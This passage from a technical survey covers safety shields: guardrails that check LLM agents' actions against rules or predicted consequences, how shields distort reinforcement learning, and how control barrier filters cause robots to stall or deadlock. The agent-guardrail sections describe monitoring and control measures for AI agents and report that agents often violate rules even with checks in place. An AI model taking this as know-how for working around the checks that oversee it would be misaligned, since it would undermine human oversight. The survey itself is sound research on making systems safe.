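where the user sets ε. Chen and colleagues took the idea of comparing the two from barrier functions, but the test does not come with a barrier function's proof. A mistake in the translation or the weights can let a violation through. In their tests on web agents, the system identified 90.1% of the rule violations and had a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Its output is a verdict with an explanation, so the agent still has to find another action.

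Agents are often bad at this. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The agents had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the shielded version, the same language model also planned each step and checked each action against the rules. The agent could try again after a rejection, but its third proposal went through regardless, so the shield was not strict.

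| Agent and task | Tasks completed: no check, check | Completed without a violation: no check, check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% |

The check blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but a single miss makes a whole episode unsafe. After a block, the agents completed at most about a quarter of their tasks. The "tax" in the title is mainly computation, since agents with a planner and a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). The check hardly reduced overall task success, and these agents almost never completed tasks safely even without it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody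 has independently replicated it. Stronger models may also recover better after a block.

### Predicting consequences

Pandya and colleagues train a small language model to estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi value of each action from a text description, using the discounted equation and reinforcement learning in a simulator. The agent's fallback is the action with the highest estimated value. Like other neural value functions, the model comes with no proof of safety.

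In a driving simulation, the trained model first did all the steering. It reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A version that received the true state instead of a text description reached the goal in 85.2% of runs and crashed or left the road in 13.2%. The best general-purpose language model, given only instructions, reached the goal in 39.5% of runs.

The model overestimated its fallback's ability to avoid failure. It identified only 56% of the actions from which the fallback would have failed. Even so, it worked better as a shield than a classifier trained to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a good fallback to that classifier hardly helped because, like the one-step test for the car, the classifier detected danger too late for recovery.

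Pandya and colleagues also tested the filter as an adviser to a simulated driver. The filter was given the correct manoeuvre and only had to phrase it persuasively. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The share that neither failed nor arrived rose from 0.4% to 10.4%, so some of the prevented failures became stalls instead of successes.

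Other filters use a general-purpose language model to predict what an action will lead to. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with newer models. In the strictest setting, the filter blocked any action with a predicted violation and had the agent revise it. The table shows scores out of 100 on office-style computer tasks.

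| Agent | Safety: no filter, filter | Task completion: no filter, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four agents, but task completion fell by four to nine points for two of them. Token use averaged 6.3 times the unfiltered level. The safety gain did not carry over reliably to simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

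When the predictions were only advice, safety fell for two of the four agents on the computer tasks. Predictions also became much less reliable further into the future, where a shield depends on them most. Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions and found that safety gains could persist. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

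### Trying the action in a simulator

If an accurate simulator exists, the shield can run the tool call in it instead of having a language model predict the result. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that operates a simulated electricity network. The check copies the current state, applies the proposed call to the copy and computes the resulting power flows, which takes 17.5 to 30 milliseconds.

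The earlier guarantees don't cover a system that has already failed. In one study, some power lines are overloaded at the start, and the agent needs several actions to relieve them. A shield that allows only actions with a fully safe result blocks the first step of any such repair, and it recovered the network in none of 21 episodes.

An alternative rule allows any action that lowers the total overload, even if it overloads a healthy line. For example, if line A is overloaded by 2 units, the rule would allow an action that leaves lines A and B each overloaded by 0.9, because the total falls to 1.8. Allowing such actions can also lead the agent into a state where it gets stuck. The best version of this rule recovered the network in 9 of the 21 episodes.

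SiLR compares the lines one by one. It rejects an action that overloads a new line or worsens an existing overload beyond a tolerance of about 5%, and the agent then proposes another. This rule succeeded in all 21 episodes and in all 120 of a larger set, where a total-overload rule succeeded in 96. In a second simulation, of energy management in buildings, it succeeded in 10 to 15 of 15 episodes, depending on the language model.

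Unlike the rule-based and predictive filters above, SiLR is proven to keep every initially healthy line from becoming overloaded, whatever the language model proposes, as long as the live system responds exactly as the simulator did. The proof does not cover recovery, which depends on the quality of the proposals, and the tolerance could let an existing overload grow by about 48% over eight steps. In the experiments, the live system was itself a simulator, so the two matched by construction. The operator of a real network would have to find out how large the simulator's errors can be and then, as with the wet road, leave a margin for them.

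## What a shield does to learning and reward

A shield that runs while an agent is learning changes the experience the agent learns from. Researchers disagree about whether this lowers the reward the agent can eventually reach. Several have found that a shield's corrections can distort learning, but Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that with an ideal shield, the best achievable reward is as high as that of any policy that never fails. These findings can both be true because the proof concerns the best policy available to the agent, while the distortions affect whether the agent finds it.

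### How corrections distort learning

An agent learns from what it tries, and a shield keeps it from trying unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from discovering the best policy. The way a shield replaces unsafe actions also affects which actions the agent tries. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the allowed set, so the agent tries actions there disproportionately often. Always substituting the same fallback action makes the agent try that action too often, while picking at random among the safe actions spreads the extra trials evenly.

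When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent also sees the result of an action it didn't propose. Suppose the car is 10.99 m from the wall at 10.2 m/s, where it must brake at about 2.1 m/s² or more. The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², but the shield brakes at 2.1 m/s² instead, and the car stays safe. If the agent records this as the result of accelerating, it learns something that is true of the car with its shield but false of the car alone.

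Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed how such errors can make the final policy worse. They began with Q-learning, in which the agent estimates each action's long-run reward in each state, called its Q-value, and picks the action with the highest Q-value. Under a shield, the agent collects data only on safe actions, so its Q-values are reliable only for those. If it picks the action that looks best overall and the shield then projects it onto the safe set, the result may not be the best safe action.

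The point robot from the section on projection can illustrate this. Its shield limits its speed toward a disc, u₁, to 0.75. Suppose a command (u₁, u₂) falls short of the highest possible reward by

(u₁ − 2)² + (u₁ + u₂ − 3)².

The best command without a shield is (2, 1), which has no shortfall. Projection changes it to (0.75, 1), with a shortfall of about 3.1. But the best safe command is (0.75, 2.25), with a shortfall of about 1.6, because a robot that has to approach more slowly should move sideways faster. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent maximize the Q-value over safe actions only, both when it acts and when it estimates the value of the next state.

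Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that should increase the reward, raise the same issue. Most train an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates how good they are. If the actor outputs one definite command, the gradient has to account for how the projected command changes with the proposal. When the shield is enforcing a linear limit, moving an unsafe proposal slightly, directly toward or away from the limit, doesn't change the command the shield sends. The correct gradient therefore has no component in that direction. An algorithm that ignores the projection includes one, so its gradient is generally biased.

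If the actor chooses at random, the shield turns many proposals into the same command on the edge of the allowed set, so the executed command no longer has an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues proved that the gradient is still unbiased if the algorithm combines the probability of the proposed command with the estimated benefit of the executed one. They did not measure how much reward methods without this correction lose, and expected the loss to depend on the problem.

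### When the correct gradient is zero

Even with the bias removed, an agent can struggle to learn because many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and so earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In the car's situation above, accelerating, coasting and braking at 2 m/s² all result in braking at 2.1 m/s². Even if braking at 3 m/s² would serve the task better, an agent that proposes to accelerate cannot discover this through small changes to its proposal, because the shield would still correct each one to braking at 2.1 m/s².

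Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to build the shield into training. One treats the shield as part of the environment, so the critic must learn the effect of the corrections from data. The other treats it as part of the policy, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection, as Gros and colleagues recommend for deterministic policies. The best achievable reward is the same either way, and for some algorithms with stochastic policies, including A2C, every update is also identical.

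With a deterministic policy, the gradient toward the limit is always exactly zero if the shield is part of the policy. If the shield is part of the environment, the gradient vanishes only to the extent that the critic is accurate, so an imperfect critic may still provide a useful gradient.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs with TD3, an algorithm of this type, on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Making the shield part of the policy, which gives the mathematically exact gradient, did slightly better on the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several runs failed to converge.

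### Credits, penalties and masks

After an override, the agent has to record what happened. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

| Option | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received |
| Penalty | Proposed | As received, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Executed | As received |
| Both | One record for each action | With a penalty for the proposed action, as received for the executed one |

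*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the executed action, because that action produced the reward. Krasowski and colleagues add that this better suits off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions their current policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms assume that their current policy chose the action, so for them it may be better to record the action the policy proposed.

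Penalties address action aliasing. A common penalty is a constant w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed commands. With w = 1, the car's agent is penalized about 16.8 for proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s² and about 4.4 for proposing to coast. The agent can therefore learn which direction is better, even though the shield makes the car do the same thing in both cases.

In principle, such a penalty does not lower the best achievable reward, because an agent can avoid it by proposing the command the shield would have chosen. But many agents explore by adding random noise to their commands. If the best safe command lies on the edge of the allowed set, the noise keeps triggering penalties, and the agent may learn to stay too far from the edge.

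The results of Markgraf and colleagues fit this explanation. With A2C, penalties greatly improved performance on the pendulum and the quadrotor, where the goal lies well inside the safe set, but slightly reduced it on the obstacle course, where the best route passes close to the obstacles. A large penalty could also seriously harm performance on the pendulum. With TD3, a suitable penalty term made the version that differentiates through the shield perform at least as well as the penalised alternative on every task, but that version took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

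Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the shield's correction often led to better agents than constant penalties or none. According to them, Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed this in 2025 with experiments on real quadrotors.

A pre-shield avoids the credit problem because it limits the agent to actions it allows, so every action the agent proposes is executed. When the list of actions is finite, the algorithm masks the unsafe ones by giving them zero probability. Pranger and Könighofer warn that a post-shield, by contrast, may bias the learning signal.

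For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the full range of commands into the safe range. If a steering angle can normally lie between −30 and 30 degrees but only −10 to 10 is safe, a proposal of 15 degrees becomes 5. Different proposals still have different effects, so there is no aliasing. But safe proposals change too, so 9 degrees becomes 3. The method also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, which is impossible for the car above because only sufficiently hard braking is safe.

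Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three methods kept the system safe. Replacement, the simplest, performed best on average, and penalising overrides improved the results further. An agent therefore does not necessarily learn best from the correction that changes its proposed action least. However, both tasks required holding a system steady, so a strong correction toward the middle of the safe set could also help with the task. The ranking may be different for a robot that has to travel.

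### The shield as part of the environment

Oh and colleagues analyse the case in which the agent learns about the shielded system as a whole. Let φ(s, a) be the action the shield executes when the agent proposes a in state s. In the filtered MDP, each proposal has the consequences of the corrected action:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

Here P is the probability of each next state s′ and r is the reward. To the agent, this is an ordinary environment in which no action is dangerous.

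The theorem requires a perfect shield, which is the ideal shield of the first section. It always outputs a safe action, meaning one that cannot take the system out of the maximal safe set, and it leaves every safe proposal unchanged. Oh and colleagues then prove three claims:

- The system never fails during training, whatever the agent proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the filtered one.
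- If a policy's long-run reward in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, run through the same shield, is within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The third claim follows from a simple observation. Every output of the shield is a safe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The outputs are therefore exactly the safe actions. For any function F that scores executed actions,

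max over all proposals a of F(φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions a of F(a).

The best value of a state is the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. By the equality above, this equation is the same whether the agent chooses freely behind the shield or chooses only among safe actions. Discounting ensures that the equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal. A policy in the filtered MDP also produces the same runs as its corrected version in the real system, so any shortfall from the best value is the same for both.

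The proof doesn't depend on how the shield picks a replacement action. Full braking, a random safe action and projection all leave the best achievable reward the same, though the choice can affect how easily the agent reaches it.

The theorem is also consistent with the findings of Gros and colleagues. Their Q-learner goes wrong because it collects data on executed actions but then chooses among all proposals. In the filtered MDP, the Q-value of a proposal includes the correction, so the robot's proposal (2, 1) would get the value of (0.75, 1), and the agent would prefer (0.75, 2.25).

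The theorem rests on several assumptions besides the perfect shield:

- Every episode starts in the maximal safe set.
- The transition probabilities, the rewards and the shield do not change over time.
- Rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less.
- The maximal safe set is non-empty and closed, and the functions involved meet standard technical conditions.
- For the second claim, the algorithm's own requirements, such as trying actions often enough, must also hold in the filtered MDP.

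The adaptive shields of the previous section change during training, so the theorem does not apply until they stop changing. It also assumes that the shield's output depends only on the current state and proposed action, but some shields have a memory, for example of how long a valve has been open. Alshiekh and colleagues had already argued that learning still converges in this case if the agent can observe the shield's memory and the shield's way of choosing replacement actions stays fixed. Oh and colleagues add the comparison with the best policy that never fails.

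### Training with a shield in practice

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a small wheeled robot. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or leaving a walled square. In the Circle task, it received more reward the faster it drove around a circle and the closer it stayed to the line, and again had to stay inside the walls. They trained each method five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

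Both shields relied on a fallback policy and a safety value function that Oh and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. The value-based shield used the value function to judge whether the robot was safe. The rollout-based shield worked like model predictive shielding. It simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback policy and treated a near standstill as the known safe state.

They compared the shielded agents with two unshielded methods. The first was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm also used to train the shielded agents, with each episode ending at the first violation. The second was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations.

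| Method | Violations during training | Reward on Goal | Reward on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based shield | None | Similar to SAC | Highest |
| Value-based shield | Some, but fewer than without a shield | Similar to SAC | Similar to SAC |
| SAC, no shield | Most on Circle, second most on Goal | Similar to the shielded agents | Below the rollout-based shield |
| CPO, no shield | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very little, but reached SAC's level with longer training |

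These results show that agents can learn well behind a shield, but they do not directly test the theorem, because neither shield was perfect. The theorem also cannot explain the higher reward on Circle, since a shield never raises the best achievable reward. The agent with the rollout-based shield also learned much faster on Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that this was because it explored more efficiently. An agent trying to go fast near a wall is likely to hit it, and the shield let the robot spend its time on useful driving instead. The shield sped up learning less on Goal, where many routes avoided the obstacles anyway.

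The unshielded SAC agent also had a reason to stay safe, because a violation ended the episode and the agent lost all later rewards. The tests did not include an agent that could benefit from crossing a wall. The step counts also exclude the training of the shield's fallback policy, which took two million steps, 20 times the number allotted to Goal. A designer can reuse the policy for many tasks if the system and its failure set stay the same.

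In earlier experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the hot-water tank. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. Both kinds found the best policy for the water tank, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance.

In the larger grid world, a robot had to visit two regions in order while avoiding an opponent that circled the centre. The only agent to find the best route had a shield, ranked three actions at each step, and received no penalty for overrides. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties learned a worse route. Ranking several actions lets the agent update its estimates for all the rejected ones at once.

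Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on which way the tile tilted. Over five runs, agents with a pre-shield earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

Most of these tasks were small, and in many the most rewarding behaviour was close to the danger. The results show that a shield need not reduce reward and often speeds up learning, but they don't establish this for every task or algorithm.

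### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares the agent with the best policy that never fails, not with the best policy overall. Suppose the car starts at rest 50 m from the wall, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and earns more the sooner it reaches the wall. The table gives the shortest possible time to the wall under three conditions.

| Condition | Time to reach the wall | Speed on arrival |
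|---|---|---|
| No safety requirement | 7.1 s | 14.1 m/s |
| Perfect shield | 8.4 s | 0 |
| Shield that requires twice the stopping distance | 9.5 s | 0 |

Every safe controller needs the first 1.3 seconds of delay to avoid crashing. The theorem shows only that a perfect shield adds no further delay. The other 1.1 seconds come from the shield's excess caution, and learning cannot recover them. The same proof, applied to the shield's smaller safe set, shows that the agent can at best match the fastest policy that stays inside that set.

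Most real shields belong in the third row, since engineers can rarely compute a perfect one. If the designer tolerates a small probability of failure, a shield generally can't be both safe and fully permissive, according to Heck and colleagues' impossibility result. A learned safe set can also be too large in places, so the agent may fail during training, as it did with the value-based shield.

The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave for future work. A shield can speed up learning by removing useless trials or slow it down by making many proposed actions equivalent. The third claim applies only once the agent has found a nearly optimal policy, and a gradient method can get stuck before then. The runs in which Markgraf and colleagues saw TD3 fail to converge are therefore consistent with the theorem, but an agent that gets stuck still loses reward.

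### Removing the shield after training

In the race to the wall, an agent behind a perfect shield that brakes fully can do as well as any safe policy by always proposing full acceleration. The car speeds up to about 12 m/s, the shield brakes at the last possible moment, and the car stops at the wall after 8.4 seconds. The agent has learned nothing about braking, so if the operator removes the shield, the same policy drives the car into the wall at 14.1 m/s.

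The guarantee therefore covers only the policy and the shield together. Alshiekh and colleagues reached the same conclusion for both ways of crediting an override. If the agent assigns the corrected action's reward to its unsafe proposal, it has no reason to stop making such proposals. If it receives a penalty instead, it tends to avoid them, but the final policy may still make some. With masking, the agent never learns how bad the masked actions are, so it may choose one once the mask is removed.

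Replacing one shield with another can also cause problems, even if both are equally permissive. An agent trained to control the point robot behind a projecting shield might propose (2, 2.25), which the shield changes to the best safe command, (0.75, 2.25). If the operator then installs a shield that stops the robot whenever a proposal is unsafe, the robot stays safe but no longer moves. Its state does not change, so the agent keeps making the same proposal.

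## How a shielded system can stop making progress

A shielded system can stay safe forever and never reach its goal. Its safe set may be smaller than necessary and leave out states the system has to pass through. The shield may be designed for the worst possible behavior of people or vehicles it does not control, and so allow hardly any actions. Or the goal may be reachable, but the shield's correction cancels the part of the command that moves the system toward it. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

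### Small safe sets and freezing robots

Suppose the car has to stop within 1 m of the wall, but an engineer requires it to keep 2 m more than its stopping distance. The car can then never get closer than 2 m. The goal lies outside the safe set, so only a larger safe set would help, not a better nominal controller or a gentler correction. Requiring twice the stopping distance instead would only delay the car, because that distance shrinks to zero as the car slows. Likewise, a robot 60 cm wide that must keep 30 cm from every obstacle cannot pass through a doorway 1 m wide, because it needs 1.2 m.

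Even when the safe set is exact, a shield can stop a robot from making progress if it makes worst-case assumptions about how others will move. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass between two pedestrians who are 6 m apart, and the shield assumes only that each walks at up to 1.5 m/s. After two seconds, each pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 m of their starting point, so the areas they could reach meet and close the gap. If the robot needs more than two seconds to get through, the shield makes it wait, although real pedestrians would probably let it pass.

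In a dense crowd, the predicted positions of the people cover every path, so the robot stops or takes needless detours. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each individual would not be enough, because people make room for one another and for the robot. They proposed predicting everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's. A shield that relies on such predictions can let the robot through, but its guarantee holds only if people do make room.

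### A robot stuck behind a disc

A correction can stall a system even when its safe set is exact and nobody else is around. Take the point robot and the disc around the origin from the section on projection. The robot's goal is now at (3, 0), on the far side of the disc. The nominal controller outputs

(3 − x₁, −λx₂),

where λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the robot steers back to the horizontal axis. Without the disc, the robot would reach the goal from anywhere, whatever the value of λ.

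At (−1, 0), the robot touches the disc and the controller proposes (4, 0), which points straight at the centre. The barrier inequality forbids any motion toward the disc here, so projection reduces the command to zero and the robot stops.

Whether it stays there depends on what happens after a small push. Let θ be the robot's angle along the edge of the disc, measured from (−1, 0). Projection removes only the part of the command that points at the centre, and the part along the edge changes the angle at the rate

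dθ/dt = sin θ · (3 + (1 − λ) cos θ).

For small angles, this is about (4 − λ)θ. The 4 comes from the pull toward the goal, which moves the robot around the disc once it is off the axis, and the λ comes from the steering, which pushes the robot back toward the axis.

If λ = 1, the angle grows at the rate 3θ, so even the slightest push frees the robot. If λ = 7, the angle shrinks at the rate 3θ, and the robot returns to the stall unless it is pushed more than 60 degrees around the disc. With λ = 7, the robot can also get stuck after starting far from the stall. From (−3, 2), it steers to the axis first and then stalls, whereas with λ = 1 it reaches the goal.

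Raising the barrier constant α does not help, because α does not appear in the equation for the angle. Changing the projection's weights can help. If the projection weights changes to u₁ four times as heavily as changes to u₂, the angle's rate of change near the stall becomes (16 − λ)θ, and the robot with λ = 7 escapes. Swapping the controller's two gains, so that it outputs (7(3 − x₁), −x₂), also works, giving a rate of 27θ with equal weights.

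### Making progress a soft requirement

The projecting shield has no information about the goal, so an obvious repair is to add a progress requirement to its optimisation. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) asks how to choose, among the safe commands, one that also makes progress. Its answer combines a barrier function h with a control Lyapunov function V. The resulting quadratic programme chooses a command u and a number δ that

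minimise ‖u‖² + pδ²

subject to

- dV/dt ≤ −cV + δ (progress);
- dh/dt ≥ −αh (safety).

The number δ relaxes the progress requirement, and the constant p sets how heavily the programme penalises this. Without δ, the programme would have no solution wherever the two requirements conflict. For the robot at (−1, 0), let V be half the squared distance to the goal and c = 1. The robot must then move right at 2 m/s or more to meet the progress requirement, but it cannot move right and meet the safety requirement. With δ, the programme always has a solution if h is a valid barrier function, but here the solution is to stand still. Raising p does not change this, because no safe command reduces the distance to the goal at that moment.

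The relaxation can even stall a system that has no obstacle nearby. Suppose a robot on a line drifts away from its goal at a speed equal to its distance x, so that dx/dt = x + u. Let V = x²/2, c = 2 and p = 1. At x = 1, the command −2 would satisfy the progress requirement, with an objective value of 4. The command −1 only cancels the drift, but its objective value is 2 (1 for the command and 1 for the relaxation), so the programme returns it and the robot stays 1 m from its goal. With p = 100, the robot would settle 10 cm away. Increasing p moves the stall closer to the goal but never removes it.

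Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, analyse where such stalls occur. In their example, a docking spacecraft avoids a collision but fails its mission because it ends up in the wrong orientation. Their modified programme eliminates every stall in the interior of the safe set and one type on its edge. It also guarantees that the system reaches the goal if it starts close enough.

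Stalls on the edge can be stable, meaning that the system returns to them after a small push. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, derived a condition for this in systems whose control input is their velocity. A stall is stable if the contour of V through it (the curve on which V is constant) bends more sharply there than the obstacle's edge. Sliding along the edge in either direction then increases V, so the robot slides back. For the disc, with V = ½(x₁ − 3)² + ½λx₂², this happens when λ is above 4, the same threshold as before.

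In their simulation, the goal was at the origin and an obstacle of radius 1.5 was centred on (0, 3). V weighted the squared horizontal distance from the goal six times as heavily as the squared vertical distance. A robot that started at (4, 4), well to the side of the obstacle, still got stuck on top of it.

Reis and colleagues rotate V around the goal as the robot nears the obstacle. An additional barrier function keeps the direction in which V rises fastest from lining up with the direction straight away from the obstacle, so the two requirements can no longer cancel each other there. With this change, the robots that had been stuck in their simulations reached the goal. Reis and colleagues prove that no stall remains on the edge but, as Tan and Dimarogonas point out, only assume that the new programme always has a solution.

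### Stalls, endless orbits and runaway motion

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies plain projection, without a Lyapunov function, applied to a nominal controller that would reach the goal from anywhere. Such a shield can create stalls only on the edge of the safe set, at points where the correction exactly cancels the motion the controller would produce. For the point robot with equal weights, this happens where the command points straight out of the safe set. The stalls' positions don't depend on α or on which barrier function describes the set.

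If a system with two state variables has to avoid a single bounded obstacle, it normally has one more unstable stall than stable stalls, so the total is odd. The disc has one unstable stall when λ is below 4. When λ is above 4, it has a stable stall at (−1, 0) and an unstable one on each side.

No controller can remove the last stall without creating some other failure. Some robots pass the disc on the left and others on the right, so a dividing line must separate their starting points. Mestres and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem by Daniel Koditschek, which implies that no continuous controller that uses only the current state can steer safely around a bounded obstacle and reach the goal from every starting point. At best, a designer can leave a single unstable stall, which traps only robots that start exactly on the dividing line.

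For linear systems with two state variables, two independent commands and a circular obstacle, some linear controller always achieves this, provided the shield is also tuned to prevent endless orbits. That controller can even converge at the same two speeds as one that gets stuck, as the swapped gains showed for the disc. But Mestres and colleagues construct a hook-shaped obstacle and a system with a single command for which every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal leaves a stable stall. A nonlinear controller might still avoid the stall.

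A shielded system can stall even when no obstacle lies between it and its goal. In another example, a robot must stay inside a circle of radius √10 centred on (0, 2), and its goal is at the origin. At (3, 3), on the edge of the circle, the nominal controller proposes the command (9, 3), because its path to the goal first leaves the circle. The shield cancels the command and the robot stays there, although it could safely drive straight to the goal.

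A shielded system can also keep moving without reaching its goal. With two state variables, a high enough α rules out endless orbits, but with three they can occur at any value of α. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a unit ball centred on (2, 0, 0) and the goal at the origin. The nominal controller makes the robot spiral toward the horizontal axis as it approaches the goal. On the far side of the ball, the shield removes the part of the motion directed at the ball's centre, and the remaining motion can carry the robot around a circle of radius 0.92 every 6.3 seconds. This orbit is unstable, so a push toward the axis sends the robot to a stall on the ball, while a push away from it frees the robot.

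Finally, the motion can grow without limit. If the edge of the safe set is bounded, as it is for the disc, a high enough α prevents this for any bounded set of starting points. An unbounded edge, such as a straight line, offers no such protection. Suppose the command u controls z, and z acts on y:

dz/dt = u and dy/dt = y + z.

To bring y back from 2, the controller has to push z below −2. If the safety rule is z ≥ −1, y grows at a rate of at least y − 1, so from any value above 1 it grows forever while the system still obeys the rule. The hidden state in Choi and colleagues' example diverged for the same reason. Every linear system with fewer commands than state variables has some straight-edged safe set in which this happens from some starting points, no matter which controller is used.

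### Design conditions for linear systems

Two papers from 2026 give tests that a designer can run in advance. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) covers a linear system with a linear nominal controller and one straight-edged limit. The system switches between two linear modes, depending on whether the shield is correcting the command. Each mode has its own matrix. If the matrix has a positive real eigenvalue, some motion in that mode grows steadily, and if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, all motions in that mode die out.

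Let A₀ be the matrix of the nominal mode and Ã that of the corrected mode. The system reaches its goal from every starting point if

- all eigenvalues of Ã have negative real parts;
- the product A₀Ã has no negative real eigenvalues.

If the nominal mode is also stable, these conditions guarantee that a single quadratic Lyapunov function decreases in both modes, so switching between them cannot undo the progress. Standard software can search for a nominal controller that meets the conditions. In a simulated aircraft with a limit on its roll rate, a controller from a standard design method already met them.

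If Ã instead has a positive real eigenvalue, some motions grow without limit. In the example with y and z, Ã has the eigenvalues 1 and −α. When the system has only one command, changing the nominal controller, α or the weights cannot remove the positive eigenvalue, so the designer has to choose a different limit or add a command.

The tests do not cover every case. The corrected mode can have growing oscillations instead of steady growth, and Mestres, Mousavi and Ames show one such system that always reaches its goal and another that diverges. Both modes can also be stable while the product condition fails, as in the two flexibly connected masses that Lawan and colleagues analyse. Nor do the conditions apply to several limits at once, nonlinear systems or obstacles such as the disc.

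*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) closes some of these gaps for systems with two state variables and one command. If the command affects the limit directly and both modes are stable, the system always reaches its goal, for every positive α and without the product condition. If Ã has a positive eigenvalue, the paper determines which starting points still lead to the goal.

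Whether the system reaches its goal can depend on α. When the nominal controller tends to overshoot and oscillate, a system with a low α recovers only from within a bounded region around the goal. Above a certain value of α, this region is no longer bounded, although the system still fails from some starting points. Choosing a low α for gentler interventions can therefore prevent the system from recovering after a large disturbance. But too high an α can cause a crash if the shield runs at intervals, as happened with the car.

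### Robots that yield to each other

When several robots each have a shield, they can block one another even on an empty floor. Suppose two robots face each other on a line, 6 m apart, each with a goal beyond the other. They must stay at least 1 m apart, and their shields split this constraint equally. If the gap is D metres and the barrier constant is 1, neither robot may approach faster than (D² − 1)/(4D) m/s. This limit is 0.375 m/s at 2 m, about 0.05 m/s at 1.1 m and zero at 1 m, where both robots stop.

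Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, define a robot as deadlocked if its shield outputs zero while its nominal controller still commands motion. They prove that two robots in this arrangement always deadlock, whatever the gains of their controllers. Raising one robot's gains does not help, because its shield still limits its speed.

Deadlock can be described as a balance of forces. The shielded command is the nominal command plus a push away from each neighbour whose minimum-distance limit is active, and in deadlock these cancel out. The robots are then exactly at the minimum distance, on the edge of the safe set. The number of possible deadlocked arrangements grows combinatorially with the number of robots. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) adds actuator limits to each robot's optimisation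 programme. These limits cannot hold a robot in place by themselves, since a command of zero is well within them.

If the two robots have equal gains and steer straight for their goals, their deadlock is unstable, like the disc stall at λ = 1. A slight sideways offset grows until they pass each other. But chance disturbances don't reliably end a deadlock. In an experiment by Grover and colleagues, three small wheeled robots stayed deadlocked until somebody intervened.

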